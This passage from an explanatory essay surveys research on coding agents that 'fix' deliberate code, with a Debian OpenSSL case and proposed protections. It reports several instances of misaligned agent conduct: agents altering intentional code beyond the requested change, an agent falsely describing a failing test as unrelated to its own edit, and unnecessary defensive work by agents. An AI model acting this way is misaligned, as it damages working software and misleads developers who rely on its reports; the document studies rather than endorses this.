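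This is overcorrection, and it doesn't depend on the code being rare. The agent judged the lines against the only requirement it had. An agent asked to add a log line to the file that contains `same_tag` is in a similar position, because the request doesn't mention timing.

Coding agents may keep mistakes from their own earlier changes. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. The agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' changes. In one example, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model reused faulty logic it had written for the previous task.

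### What pull requests record

Some claims about agents in use are poorly sourced. *The bug fix paradox*, a post from Amazon about its coding tool Kiro, says that agents are nearly twice as likely as humans to add guard clauses (early checks for bad input) and defensive error handling, but it cites no study. The claim's wording resembles that of *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), a sponsored article on Stack Overflow's blog by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review.

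The company's original study, CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), found the opposite. It compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI involvement with 150 that did not, and gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group. Code in that group often lacked null checks and early returns. The sponsored article seems to have misreported missing checks as added ones. Kiro may have had another source, but its figure shouldn't count as evidence of over-editing. Zhu and colleagues found a lot of needless defensive code in large repairs, but they did not compare models with human programmers.

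The study also found that naming inconsistencies were nearly twice as common in the AI pull requests, and CodeRabbit suggests that agents drift from a project's own conventions toward "generic defaults". A preference for common patterns learned in training would have this effect on new code, but the study doesn't show that agents impose those defaults on existing code. It also counted problems per pull request, so larger changes would produce more of them even if the code were no worse.

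*Agentic Refactoring* (2025) measured how often coding agents refactor code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does, in open-source Java projects. It found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits. Only 26.1 percent of the commits stated refactoring as an aim, and the rest contained 18,801 of the refactorings, or 37 percent. This is not a rate of over-editing, because some of these refactorings will have been necessary. Adding a feature, for example, may require renaming or moving something. Where refactoring was a stated aim, small edits for consistency, which could remove a deliberate construct, made up only a slightly larger share of agents' refactorings than of humans'.

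Developers don't appear to revert coding agents' changes often, as they might if agents regularly damaged working code. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32 percent lower than for human commits. The study also examined the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had written only a third as many of these commits as would be expected from its share of the project's commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs slightly less often than human ones.

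These figures make it unlikely that agents cause widespread, obvious damage. They are much weaker evidence about whether agents wrongly "fix" deliberate code, because developers revert a change only after someone notices the harm. Brief reviews may miss it, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that pull requests from two agents, Devin and Codex, typically get one or two quick human reviews.

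Tests also miss many changes in behaviour. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 performance improvements that agents had written and projects had accepted. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the accompanying tests didn't cover. The sample is small, and a change in behaviour isn't always harmful, but nobody had reason to revert a change whose effect they hadn't seen.

The commit data also bear on one of the rival explanations. Bug-fix keywords appeared in 55.4 percent of Claude Code's commits, 1.32 times the human rate in the same projects. Agents in use therefore seem to work very often on requests that imply something is broken. Jin and Chen found that models wrongly rejected correct code most often when given requests of this kind.

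### A case from before language models

In 2006, a Debian maintainer made one of the best-documented mistakes of this kind without any help from a language model. Debian is a version of Linux, and the mistake was in its copy of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to generate secret keys. *Valgrind*, a tool that detects the use of memory before a program has put anything in it, had produced warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator. The maintainer traced them to this line, which appeared in two places:

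```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

In one place, `buf` was the memory where the generator would later write its output. Mixing in its existing contents added little, and OpenSSL already had a setting to leave the line out. In the other, `buf` held the unpredictable data that the generator needed as a seed. The maintainer removed both lines. After that, almost the only thing that varied between keys of the same type and size was the process ID, which had about 32,000 possible values, so an attacker could try them all. Debian disclosed the problem in May 2008.

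Using uninitialised memory is usually a mistake, so the suspicion was reasonable. Engler and colleagues built a similar suspicion into their checkers. The maintainer had asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list, where one reply favoured removing them. The essential line had no comment, and the line that was safe to remove had only "purify complains". The comment was about a warning from another tool of the same kind and didn't explain what the code was for.

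We know what the Debian code did, what the comments around it said and why the maintainer changed it, but reports about coding agents seldom include all three. Karpathy's account doesn't make clear whether a comment marked his custom routine as deliberate, or why the models said they preferred the standard component. Mahmud and colleagues had full records of the agents that cleaned up altered code, but that code had no purpose to protect.

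Session logs could supply better cases. *SWE-chat* labels the moments when users push back, with one category for users who explicitly undo or refuse the agent's work. Searching that category for users who told the agent that the old code was intentional would be an easy way to find overcorrections, along with the surrounding file and the agent's explanation. Not every rejection would be an overcorrection of this kind. In one published example, an agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections, and nothing suggests that the setting was unusual.

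Even a large collection of such cases would not show how often agents overcorrect. A developer who finds the timing-safe loop gone may file a complaint, but nobody reports that an agent opened the file and left the loop alone. Fifty complaints could come from 100 encounters with deliberate code or from 100,000. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to identify the deliberate constructs in a set of files beforehand, then check every session in which an agent opened one of those files.

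The agent's explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted. In Imbue's test, Claude Sonnet described a failing test as unrelated to its changes when its own edit had caused the failure. An agent may call a loop "inefficient" whether it replaced the loop for that reason or because a different form was more common in its training data.

### Comments, instructions and tests as protection

Developers can try to protect deliberate code by explaining it in comments. Earlier experiments suggest this may work, since comments changed both the code that models wrote and how they judged existing code. But those models were completing or judging code, and a comment may have less effect on an agent editing a file for another purpose.

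Telling an agent who made a change seems to make little difference. Tan and colleagues compared conflicting edits that appeared silently with ones that came with a message attributing them to the user. With the message, one of four models solved 2.5 percentage points more tasks and the other three solved 0.5 to 2.5 points fewer, differences small enough to be chance. The edit history did not help either in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. A comment that gives a reason, such as "no early exit, because it would leak the tag through timing", might help more than either, because the agent could see from it what would break.

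Instruction files can strongly affect what coding agents do. An outdated file sometimes led Codex CLI to rewrite working code, so a file that is kept accurate could plausibly stop the agent from rewriting deliberate code.

A test of whether comments protect deliberate code could borrow its design from *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by agents. Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one fact about the project. In one pair, the agent has to replace an older expression for counting bits with a newer Python method. In one version, every environment that runs the program supports the new method, so a fallback for older Python versions is unnecessary. The other version removes or reverses that fact. Researchers could give agents the same file with and without a comment explaining an odd line, ask for an unrelated change, and count how often they keep the line. A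 third version with an irrelevant comment would show whether the explanation matters or any comment has the same effect.

Tests can protect deliberate code regardless of how the agent reads a comment. Kiro describes a workflow in which the agent first defines the inputs that trigger a bug. It then records the old code's results on other inputs and requires the repaired code to match them. In the cron-utils case, the bug affected ranges that wrap around, so a schedule with a step of 12 months would count as behaviour to preserve. A test for that schedule should fail if the agent changes the limit of 13 to 12. But the agent proposes which behaviour is faulty, and if it mistakes the limit itself for the bug, it may classify correct behaviour as faulty unless the developer corrects it. Kiro acknowledges that properties such as performance are harder to test this way, so the workflow would probably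 not protect the timing of `same_tag`.
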